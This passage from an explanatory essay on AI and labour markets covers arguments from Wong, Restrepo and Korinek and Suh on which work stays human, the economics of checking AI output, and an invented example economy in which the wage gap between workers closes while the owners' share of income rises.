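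Some work may stay with people because it depends on experience that AI doesn't have. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that AI learns from records, which leave out much of what a teacher notices when a student stops paying attention or a doctor learns from giving bad news. In Wong's model, some tasks require this first-hand skill, so people keep doing them however cheap compute becomes. Cheap AI also makes other goods more abundant, so customers spend a larger share of their income on these tasks, which raises pay for the skill.

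One of Wong's examples is IKEA, whose chatbot came to handle about 47% of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. This shows that a company can find other work for people after automating their jobs, but not that design consulting will always need a person.

Restrepo expects few such limits. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if AI could offer the equivalent of a team of the world's best at any hour. Some people would, and Thompson and colleagues think sport loses much of its value without human struggle. Wong's case is stronger where customers care about having a person do the work than where they mainly want a good result.

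*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will still have to decide what AI systems should do, check their work and take responsibility for it. Without enough human checking, the paper argues, AI could produce large amounts of work that looks useful but isn't. This human work needs judgement, so the people who can do it might earn a high premium.

There may not be many jobs checking AI's work, however. If checking an hour of skilled work takes three minutes, one person can check the work that 20 people used to do. Demand would have to grow twentyfold to keep all 20 employed. If AI could also check the work reliably, people might keep only the legal responsibility for it, which an insurer could take on instead.

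Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. This reduces output, though only slightly at first. But in a simulation where the government slows automation enough to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

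### When the premium disappears and owners gain

The skill premium compares workers only with each other, so it can vanish while the gap between workers and owners grows. Here is an invented economy with 50 skilled and 50 unskilled workers:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled pay | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Unskilled pay | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Skilled pay divided by unskilled pay | 2 | 1 |
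| Total income | $10 million | $20 million |
| Paid to workers | $6 million (60%) | $5 million (25%) |
| Paid to owners | $4 million | $15 million |

Wage inequality has disappeared and unskilled workers have had a 25% raise, but owners' income has nearly quadrupled. If a few people own most of the computers and companies, total inequality has probably risen.

Average pay can rise while workers' share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would currently have both effects, though pay could fall in some sectors.

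US workers' share of income has fallen by six percentage points since the early 2000s, but the fall began long before generative AI, and real pay rose over much of that period. The models differ on whether wages would keep rising if AI did nearly all skilled work. But in both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, most income eventually goes to the owners of compute or other capital. Restrepo suggests that governments could tax and redistribute some of that income, or treat compute as a public resource and pay everyone a share of what it earns.
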